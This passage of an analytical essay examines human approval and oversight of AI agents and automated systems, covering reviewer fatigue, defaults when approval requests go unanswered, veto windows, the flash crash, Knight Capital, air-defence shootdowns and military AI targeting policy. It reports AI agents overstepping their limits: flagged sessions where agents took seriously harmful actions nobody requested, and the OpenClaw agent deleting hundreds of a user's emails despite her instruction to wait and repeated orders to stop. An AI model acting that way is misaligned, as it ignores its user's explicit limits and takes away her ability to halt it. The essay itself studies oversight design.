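Anthropic also examined sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose which mode to work in, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they are not rates for all sessions.

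People can catch much more under other conditions. In one part of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people with no software background approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. Participants blocked 59.6% of these seven, spending only about eight seconds on each request.

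The prevalence effect would predict their higher catch rate, because nearly 40% of the requests were unwanted. But the actions were also easier to understand than a computer command, and the participants, tasks and kinds of harm differed from those in Anthropic's experiment. Rarity may therefore explain only part of the gap between 13.6% and 59.6%.

### A model of a reviewer who tires

If every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, asking about more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this possibility with a simple formula for the reviewer's reliability:

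r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, l − C))

Here l is the number of requests sent to the reviewer so far, and r(l) is the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action at that point. C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before their attention declines. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the minimum reliability, r_min, at 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request. At the 45th, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6, and from the 65th on it stays at 0.2.

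Suppose one action in 100 is harmful and equally likely to come at any point. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees all 100 actions catches the harmful one 56% of the time. If a filter lets 50 of the harmless actions go ahead without review, the reviewer sees only the other 50 and catches the harmful one 87% of the time. Even if the filter wrongly let the harmful action through one time in ten, the catch rate would be 78%.

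A filter that chose 50 actions at random would let the harmful one through half the time, and the catch rate would fall to about 44%. Asking less often improves safety in this model only if the filter can identify which actions are less likely to be harmful.

Turan's simulation uses 125 deliberately difficult actions by a coding agent. Turan labelled 83 of them as dangerous, meaning the system should block them or ask a person. An AI model gave the less clear-cut actions a risk score, fixed rules scored the rest, and every action above a chosen score went to the simulated reviewer. In a separate analysis that ignored fatigue, the best policy was to ask about almost everything, but when the reviewer could tire, it was better to ask about fewer actions.

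| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the optimum | Dangerous actions that pass at the optimum | Dangerous actions that pass when the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, for example, 42% of dangerous actions pass at the optimum, either because the system did not ask about them or because the tired reviewer approved them. When the system asks about everything, 57% pass. These percentages are high partly because the AI model was poor at scoring these difficult actions. Turan claims only that the optimum lies below full review, not that the percentages would apply elsewhere.

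Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve without fitting it to real reviewers, and says the result follows directly from the assumption that people tire as requests accumulate. The simulated reviewer never recovers, whereas a person might after a break. The result doesn't depend on dangerous actions being rare, because two-thirds of the actions are dangerous. Turan calls for a study of real people to replace the assumed curve.

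Anthropic's results suggest that real reviewers could start out much less reliable than Turan's, whose reliability begins at 100% and never falls below 20%. Anthropic's testers began at about 17% and ended at about 5%. If people are that unreliable from the start, sending them fewer requests can prevent only a small part of the harm. The company would need to find out why they approve dangerous commands even when they are fresh.

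A shorter list of requests may not make people more careful either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, another group of 44 people used a system in which an AI model permitted eight of the 18 actions automatically. They answered only ten requests, seven of them for unwanted actions, but blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by people who answered all 18. This is consistent with Turan's model, in which 18 requests would not tire a reviewer with a capacity of 25. However, some participants may have assumed that the system had already removed anything dangerous, a risk that Turan's model leaves out.

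## What the system does when nobody answers in time

Some approval requests never get an answer. The engineer may be asleep, in a meeting, or still working through the 50 requests that came first. The system's default on silence is what it does then, even if it only keeps waiting. Designers can choose this default, but if they don't, it will be whatever the code happens to do when no answer arrives.

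| Default on silence | Safe when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Waiting would do more harm than a mistake | The action is wrong and nobody saw the request |
| Refuse | Nothing gets worse in the meantime | The harm continues or grows |
| Hold in a safe state | A stable state exists and the system can reach it | Other people or systems depend on it continuing |
| Take a smaller, reversible step | The step limits the harm and somebody can undo it | The step is too weak or has lasting effects |
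| Pass the request to someone else | Enough time remains for a second person to understand it | The second person has less time and knows less |

The choice between proceeding and refusing depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let q be the probability that the proposed action is wrong, W the loss from carrying out a wrong action, and D the loss from failing to carry out a right one. Proceeding costs qW on average and refusing costs (1 − q)D, so proceeding is better when

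q < D / (D + W)

Suppose deleting the wrong customer records would cost the company $100,000, while leaving real duplicates in place overnight would cost $10. Proceeding without an answer is then better only if fewer than one in 10,000 such proposals is wrong. For the network attack, suppose losing the customer records would cost $500,000 and disconnecting the database for a false alarm would cost $5,000. Disconnecting is then better unless more than 99% of the alarms are false.

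The formula leaves out people who exploit the default. An attacker who knows that the database disconnects itself when nobody answers could take the company's website down by faking an attack at three in the morning. If silence means refusal, the attacker could instead flood the engineer with requests until the important one expires.

### A veto window that ends in action

After a message such as "this will run in 60 seconds unless you cancel", the action runs unless the human stops it. This puts the human on the loop rather than in the loop, even though the message may look like an approval request. The difference is large when answers are often late, because the action runs before they arrive.

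In the network example, 28% of the engineer's answers arrive within 60 seconds. Suppose the engineer correctly judges 88% of harmful proposals and 88% of useful ones, and is just as accurate when answering quickly.

| | Silence means no | Silence means yes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals that take effect | 3% | 75% |
| Useful proposals that take effect | 25% | 97% |

The engineer's judgement and the 25% catch rate are the same in both columns. When silence means no, the default stops most of the harmful proposals that the engineer never reaches, but also most of the useful ones. A company could reduce the danger of a veto window by starting the countdown only after somebody opens the request. An engineer's absence would then no longer count as consent, unless the engineer had opened the request before being called away.

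### When stopping is dangerous

Refusal is a good default for a payment. If nobody approves it by the deadline, the money stays in the account and the company can usually pay the next morning, perhaps with a late fee. An aircraft in mid-air, by contrast, has to keep flying while the pilot considers a request. A chemical reactor that generates its own heat may still need cooling after an operator shuts off the supply of ingredients. On a power grid, supply has to match demand continuously, so disconnecting a large power station as a precaution could cause a blackout.

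In such places the safe default is often a simpler way of running. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) takes this approach. It is voluntary guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with other agencies from the US and six other countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as a dam or a water treatment works. The guidance asks owners to design AI systems so that they can fail without disrupting critical operations, and to return the process to traditional automation or manual control. It also asks them to set the thresholds for that return in advance, and to add the AI's possible failures to their existing safety procedures, including how to bypass or replace it.

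An operator who has not answered a request can't be counted on to take over the plant by hand, so traditional automation is a more dependable fallback than manual control in this case. Operators also get out of practice at manual control, as Bainbridge and CISA both warn.

The guidance also advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because AI systems may be too slow for some processes. It says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Where AI does adjust the controls, it suggests using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. These recommendations come from experienced agencies rather than from trials, and each industry still has to define its own safe states.

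### How agent platforms handle an unanswered request

When an AI agent works with ordinary business software, the system can usually refuse an action that nobody approves in time, and AWS recommends this as the typical fallback. Its guidance lists approval steps with no time limit as a common mistake, because an agent can stall indefinitely when its reviewer is away. Developers can set a time limit on the approval step in Step Functions, an AWS service that runs a job as a sequence of steps. When the time runs out, the service can notify a second reviewer, alert management or block the operation, as the developer specifies. Developers using Bedrock Agents, another AWS product, have to build the time limit into their own application.

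Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* is documentation for developers who build agents on its platform. It describes questions from outside tools, which typically wait minutes, and stored workflows, which can wait months or years without keeping the agent running. One sample program gives the reviewer of an expense claim seven days. Another sends a reminder after four hours and escalates the request to a manager after 24 hours.

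The samples also show how a default can arise by accident. Cloudflare's timeout example treats an expired request as an empty answer, checks for it and stops. The basic example on the same page processes the expense without this check. If an expired request returns an empty answer, a developer who copied only the basic example would build a system that pays every claim nobody reviews.

Escalation works much better when reviewers have a day to answer than when they have a minute. Suppose the company gave the engineer 30 of the 60 seconds, then moved the request to an equally quick colleague. About 5% of requests would get an answer in time, compared with 28% if the engineer had kept the request for the full minute. Sending each request to both at once and accepting the first answer would raise the share to almost half, but the faster reviewer would then decide, and that may be the one who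 checked less.

### The agent that deleted a researcher's email

These defaults all depend on the system waiting for an answer. In February 2026, Summer Yue asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to look through her email inbox. Yue was Director of Alignment at Meta, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), she told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting messages anyway.

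Yue's screenshot shows that at 6:00 pm she asked what the agent was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent continued to run commands. A note with one command called it the "nuclear option". The command would put everything older than 15 February in the trash unless it was on a list of messages to keep. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

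Yue wrote that the same approach had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens the record of earlier work to fit the amount of text its model can handle at once. She believes her instruction was lost in the process. The screenshot shows what the agent did but can't confirm this explanation.

The approval requirement existed only as a sentence in the conversation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* discusses the case and points out that such an instruction is not necessarily an enforced limit. On the AWS and Cloudflare platforms, the program that runs the job can pause it, so the pause does not depend on the model's memory. That protection still fails if the agent can reach the inbox by another route.

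Yue could not use a veto either, because her messages did not interrupt the commands. A dependable stop button has to halt the program that runs the commands, or remove its access to the account, without relying on the model to respond to a message. It should also work from wherever the user is likely to be.

### Stages, undo and rate limits

A company can also give people more time by making harm build up slowly or making it reversible. Both lengthen the time budget's H, the period before irreversible harm.

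A rate limit caps how much a system can do in a given period. If Yue's email account had allowed an agent only ten deletions a minute, taking ten minutes to reach her computer would have lost her about 100 messages. The limit also slows legitimate work. At the same rate, cleaning up the 40,000 duplicate records would take almost three days.

Staged execution carries out a small part of the action, then waits to see whether anything goes wrong. Each stage needs to last long enough for its mistakes to become visible. Suppose 2% of the supposed duplicates are really separate customers, and the agent first deletes 400 records chosen at random. About eight of these deletions will be mistakes. If the agent waits a day before the next batch, and each affected customer has a 10% chance of complaining in that time, the company has a 55% chance of learning about the problem. If it waits a week, and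 each customer's chance of complaining rises to 30%, the company's chance rises to 91%.

Undo lets a person correct the action afterwards. If the agent archives the records for a month before erasing them, an engineer who misses a 60-second veto window still has a month to object. The company has to test that it can restore the records, including any invoices linked to them. Undo offers little protection if an agent sends a password to a stranger.

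### Five seconds in May 2010

Financial exchanges have also used automatic halts to interrupt trading that moves too fast for people to control. The best-known example comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash and published *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces its executive summary.

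At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini futures contracts, which follow the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's algorithm was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders probably bought the first batch and then began selling aggressively. Volume rose, so the algorithm sold faster. The sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier large sale, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that factored in price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

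The E-Mini fell about 3% in the four minutes before 2:45. Then, in 14 seconds, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, mostly among themselves, and added only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped another 1.7%. At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's Stop Logic safeguard paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover, even though the fund company's algorithm continued selling until about 2:51.

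Five seconds is too short for people to investigate a falling market, but the pause probably helped by giving buyers time to return before the next trade. The exchange still accepts new orders during a pause, according to FIA, the futures industry's trade association. The timing makes it likely that the pause helped, though a single event can't prove that prices would have kept falling without it. The gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of orders waiting in the market initially remained far lower than before.

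FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators later concluded that the pause had worked well, but could be too short if major news caused a large market movement. People would then need time to understand the news as well as to place orders.

Other automatic pauses on the same afternoon seem to have made things worse. At about 2:45, trading systems paused at many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares, so that staff could work out whether the prices were errors, whether exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market. Some switched to manual trading but could cover only part of their usual range as volume rose almost tenfold.

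Sell orders kept arriving, but there were few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level, some at a penny or less and others at up to $100,000. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator cancelled all of these trades, an option most businesses don't have.

The exchange's pause stopped both buying and selling of the E-Mini, whereas the firms' pauses removed potential buyers while other people went on selling. It was reasonable for each firm to stop, but their pauses harmed a market that depended on them. AI agents at many companies could cause a similar problem if they all stopped to wait for approval during the same emergency.

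In June 2010 the SEC approved a trading halt that applied to all US exchanges at once. Trading in a stock would stop for five minutes if its price moved 10% within the preceding five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports. Five minutes gives a person time to check for an error or read a news report, but not to investigate a complicated fault.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

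An exchange's halt protects the market from a sudden price movement, but a firm may still need its own way to stop a faulty program. The trading firm Knight Capital didn't have one on 1 August 2012, when its automated order router malfunctioned. The SEC's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, describes the events. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

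Knight had installed new code on its eight servers in stages over several days, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which the new orders activated by accident. Power Peg split each customer's order into smaller ones, but a change in 2005 had disabled the part that detected when the order was complete, so it kept sending orders. The staged installation did not expose the fault because the orders that triggered it did not arrive until 1 August.

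The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. This left Knight with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

In the 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but they were not designed as alerts and staff generally did not review them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an automatic alarm, and the limit was not connected to the router, so trading continued when staff did not intervene.

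Knight's final positions were more than 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit. At the average rate, they would have passed that limit in less than a second, too soon for anyone to approve a halt. An automatic halt could have come in time, but the account also held positions from other sources, so Knight might have needed a higher threshold to avoid stopping ordinary business.

### When waiting does more harm than a mistake

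Knight's loss supports the objection that waiting for human approval can also cause harm. The router remained connected to the market while staff looked for the cause. It accounted for about 1% of US share trading, so disconnecting it by mistake would have delayed customers' orders and cost Knight business. If a needless disconnection would have cost $5 million, compared with the $460 million lost by waiting, disconnecting would have been the better choice unless a false alarm was at least about 99% likely.

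A delay can harm people who have no say in the decision. Knight's trades moved the prices of dozens of stocks, so some other investors got worse prices and others got better ones. In the network example, customers would lose their private data if the company waited for an engineer who was asleep. Requiring the agent to always wait for approval would protect them from the agent's mistakes but not from the attack.

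This objection is strongest when the urgent action is a halt that does limited harm. It gives much less support to automatic repairs. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the malfunction worse. The objection is weaker still for the database clean-up, because leaving duplicate records in place until morning does almost no harm. It is much harder to apply in air defence, where either a delay or a mistaken shot may lead to deaths.

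A company can reduce the conflict between speed and judgement by deciding beforehand when a system should stop. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Before 1 August, senior staff could have agreed how large an unexplained position would justify disconnecting the router, then set it to halt automatically at that size. On the day, they would have had to approve only the restart, and the router would have caused no new losses while they looked for the fault.

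## Military systems: air defence, target approval and nuclear warning

A warship's crew may have to decide whether to fire on an approaching aircraft before they know what it is. If it is about to attack, waiting may get them killed, and if it is an airliner, firing will kill the passengers. The aircraft's approach limits their time to decide, as an incoming nuclear missile would limit a president's. Officers who approve bombing targets usually have more control over their pace, but they may still have only seconds for each target if a computer proposes enough of them.

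### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, displays and missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation, which compared the system's recordings with what the crew remembered.

The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship fired about seven minutes after takeoff. Fogarty found that the captain, Will Rogers, decided to shoot only about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he became aware of the aircraft as a possible threat. In that time he was also directing the gun battle, and his crew were sending radio warnings that the airliner did not answer. Most went out on a military frequency it could not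 receive.

The crew told Rogers that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. The recordings showed that the aircraft was climbing and broadcasting a civilian identification code. The misidentification seems to have come from an operator's mistake. He had left his identification equipment pointed at Bandar Abbas for about 90 seconds after the airliner departed, and probably picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground. After somebody announced an F-14, other crew members also began to identify the aircraft as one.

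The altitude error had more to do with the display. The large screens in front of Rogers showed the aircraft's position and heading but not its altitude. An operator could tell whether it was climbing only by comparing readings taken at different times from a small display. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US military officer, recommended putting altitude beside the aircraft's symbol on the large screens. In a 2001 paper on data quality in two disasters, Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma discuss another possible cause. The system had changed the airliner's track number and reused the old one for a distant American aircraft, so anyone who asked about the old number would have received information about the wrong aircraft.

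Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. He blamed stress and said the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what they expected. This is a fair reading of the recordings, but Fogarty treated a correct number on a small display as information Rogers had. By Sterz and colleagues' standard, Rogers lacked epistemic access. The Navy was also investigating itself, and Crowe did not acknowledge until 1992 that the ship had been in Iranian waters.

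The case suggests that fast, accurate sensors do not help much if a person has under four minutes to piece together the information from several places. It is poor evidence of automation bias, because Aegis neither recommended the shot nor fired by itself. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had correctly judged that the same aircraft was not a threat, but his decision was much easier because he was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

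### Patriot batteries, 2003

Automation had a larger part in two shootdowns by the Patriot air defence system during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot is a ground-based system that detects and classifies aircraft and missiles, and can fire at them automatically. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

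In 2004, the UK Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the Tornado's loss. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. They had about a minute to decide. They believed a missile was heading for them and fired.

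The inquiry traced the mistake to decisions made long before that minute. The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from anywhere in the world, though Iraq posed a much narrower threat, and tighter rules might have excluded a Tornado. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poorer picture of the surrounding airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but gave them little practice in recognising false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them while they waited.

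The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the computer had mistaken only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been false. Crews who had trained for heavy missile attacks had no reason to expect such a high share. The board described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and wanted operators to have more control over it.

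Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, reconstructed the second shootdown in his book *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado's loss, crews kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. When a false missile track appeared on the screens on 2 April, an officer ordered the launchers brought to ready. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired. On this account, the order was meant only to prepare the launchers, but it had the effect of approving the launch, because once they were ready the system would fire unless somebody stopped it.

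A ballistic missile can arrive too soon for a considered decision, and several arriving together may leave no time for any decision, so these inquiries do not show that people should decide every air-defence shot. The 2003 losses show that in such cases the people who write the classification rules and choose the firing mode do much of the judging in advance.

### Minutes to decide on a nuclear launch

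A missile fired from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take 10 to 15. As an illustration, warning centres might need 4 minutes to detect and assess an attack, aides 6 to gather advisers and explain the options, and missile crews 10 to receive and carry out an order with some margin. These steps total 20 minutes, which would leave the president 10 minutes to decide on a response to a missile from Russia and no time for one from a nearby submarine. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to answer a blip on a radar screen.

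The deadline comes partly from policy. Launching quickly would save America's land-based missiles from destruction in their silos, though it would not stop the incoming missiles. This option is called launch under attack. A president willing to lose those missiles could wait for the warheads to land, then respond with submarines, which are very hard for an attacker to destroy. In 2013 the Obama administration told the military to look for ways to rely less on launch under attack, but kept the option. Its supporters argue that an enemy who expects to destroy the land-based missiles before they can be launched has more reason to strike. Giving up the option would give a president much more time to decide than any faster computer could.

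On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow, was responsible for judging the warning and passing it up the chain of command, but had no authority to launch anything himself. Within about five minutes he reported a false alarm. Investigators later decided that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

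Petrov later said that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles instead of five, that he distrusted a system the military had rushed into service, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. None of these reasons came from the warning itself, and he admitted that he had not been sure. His superiors might also have doubted the alarm and could have waited for radar, so it is an exaggeration to say that his report alone prevented a war. Most of what the public knows about his reasoning comes from his own accounts years afterwards.

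American officers faced a similar problem in June 1980, when a faulty computer chip produced false reports of incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing. They noticed that the pattern made no sense and that the sensors showed no launch. In both countries, people caught the error by checking the warning against independent information. If an AI system had already merged the satellite and radar data into a single assessment with a confidence score, an officer would have had more time to decide but less independent information to check the assessment against.

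In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political statements with no inspections to verify them, and Russia has not joined them.

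Congress may put part of the American promise into law. A draft defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would ban AI and autonomous systems from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. A ban on AI launch decisions would do little to solve Petrov's problem, since a president could still personally order a launch based on a false assessment.

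### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Officers who approve bombing targets are usually not under immediate attack themselves. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *"Lavender": The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system, Lavender, that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said it had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

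One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. Abraham's sources said the main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in such roles. They said the army had manually examined a sample of several hundred names, found the system right about 90% of the time, and then approved its use.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If the 90% accuracy figure held for the entire list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. Confirming that a target is male would miss nearly all of these errors, such as a civilian with the same nickname as a fighter or a man who has been given a fighter's old phone. The figures do not show how many people the army attacked based on the list, because marking someone and bombing them were separate steps.

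The Israel Defense Forces denied to The Guardian that they use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. They described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently to check that it meets the conditions in international law and the army's own rules.

Both sides therefore accept that the database exists but disagree about how officers used it. The sources were insiders, and several gave compatible accounts, but readers cannot check who they were, what they saw or how typical their units were. The army's reply describes what analysts are supposed to do. Either account could be true of some units, and only the army has the records that would show how long its analysts spent on each name.

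Some of the time pressure was real. Abraham also described software that alerted officers when a marked man entered his home, and he might soon leave again. But analysts could have reviewed his file days earlier to decide whether he was a militant, leaving only his location and the danger to other people in the house to check in the final minutes.

### American targeting in 2026

In June 2026 Bloomberg News reported on a revised US doctrine for choosing targets, which the Pentagon had approved in April without announcing it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, NDTV's syndicated copy of the report, the doctrine contrasts present practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used for other machines, people would move from being in the loop to being on the loop. The doctrine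 also says that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

| Claim | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The doctrine has a new chapter on AI in targeting | Bloomberg's reading of the document; a Joint Staff spokesperson | Confirmed |
| AI may one day initiate actions under human monitoring | The doctrine's text, as Bloomberg quotes it | Confirmed as a vision of the future, not as current practice |
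| Pentagon AI does not select or strike targets by itself | A Pentagon official | An official assurance without published evidence |
| The military used Anthropic's tools in its Iran operations | Bloomberg's reporting | Reported, without details of the tasks |
| AI contributed to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran | None in Bloomberg's report | Not established |

The Minab strike killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the Pentagon opened an investigation. Bloomberg mentions the strike because the new doctrine also covers reducing civilian harm in more detail. News coverage that mentions both is not evidence that a machine proposed the school as a target, or that a person with more time would have spotted the mistake.

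The Pentagon official also said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". How much that guarantees depends on which decisions count as critical. The statement would be true whether an officer approved a list of 50 targets with one yes or examined each target for an hour. On the day of Bloomberg's report, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting, and said that human judgement would remain central to every targeting decision.

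The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials had identified risks in using their systems in the field, and four told the auditors that their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent the rest. The survey also covered how officials develop these tools, so it does not show how carefully anyone reviews a target.

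### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is that designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate a weapon. The directive defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it does not ban them. Most of them need approval from three senior officials before development and again before deployment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the deputy secretary of defence can waive that review for an urgent military need.

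The 2023 text was still the latest version in March 2026. On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the text to be updated within 90 days (by 3 September) and reviewed every year after that. The update could change any provision, and the law requires the secretary of defence to notify Congress of a change within 30 days. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the order made a fairly obscure document central to an argument in Washington about safeguards.

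The directive does not define "appropriate levels". A US government paper from 2018 calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level may differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service adds that human judgement over the use of force can consist of a broader decision about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander who sends an autonomous drone into a defined area for an hour could exercise such judgement without seeing any of the targets it attacks.

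Some flexibility makes sense, because requiring a person to approve every shot would prevent a ship from defending itself against a salvo of missiles, while a rule loose enough to allow that defence would be far too weak for a bombing campaign. But the directive does not set separate rules for each case either. It sets no minimum time for a decision, no limit on how many targets one person may approve in an hour, and no list of facts that person must see. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguity in the 2012 version, and the Arms Control Association noted that the new text left the phrase unexplained.

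The directive also requires operators' displays to show clearly which actions the person has to take and which the system will take, and a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area must stop or ask the operator again. A display that met the first requirement should have warned the Patriot crew on 2 April 2003 that "ready" meant "fire". However, weapons that defend a base or a ship against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them and they engage only objects, not people. An exemption based on the intended target offers little protection when the system misclassifies what it detects, as the Patriot computer did when it took both aircraft for missiles.

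The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so software that only ranks people or buildings for a human to approve would probably fall outside it, even if its suggestions led to far more deaths than any autonomous drone. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. For target approval, the distinction between a weapon and the software that supplies its targets may matter more.

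The Senate committee's draft would define human judgement more fully. Operators would need ways to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each selection. The draft would also create a central record of failures and near misses. These requirements would make later investigation much easier. As the Arms Control Association describes them, however, they would not specify how long an operator should have for each decision. The office that would have to test the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

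Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the speed of the update. In a letter to the Pentagon, he asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops, and warned that an enemy might trigger such attacks by manipulating hastily fielded systems. His concern also applies to target approval. An enemy who learned which patterns a system uses to identify targets could feed it convincing false ones, and a reviewer with 20 seconds to decide would probably not notice that they were false.

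The dispute has also drawn in suppliers. The Arms Control Association reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon retaliated. Anthropic maintained that its technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The memorandum that ordered the new directive also requires agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system on which the military depends. It leaves accountability for military AI with commanders rather than outside regulators. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, are among the specialists who have assessed the memorandum.

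### More time for each target, or more targets

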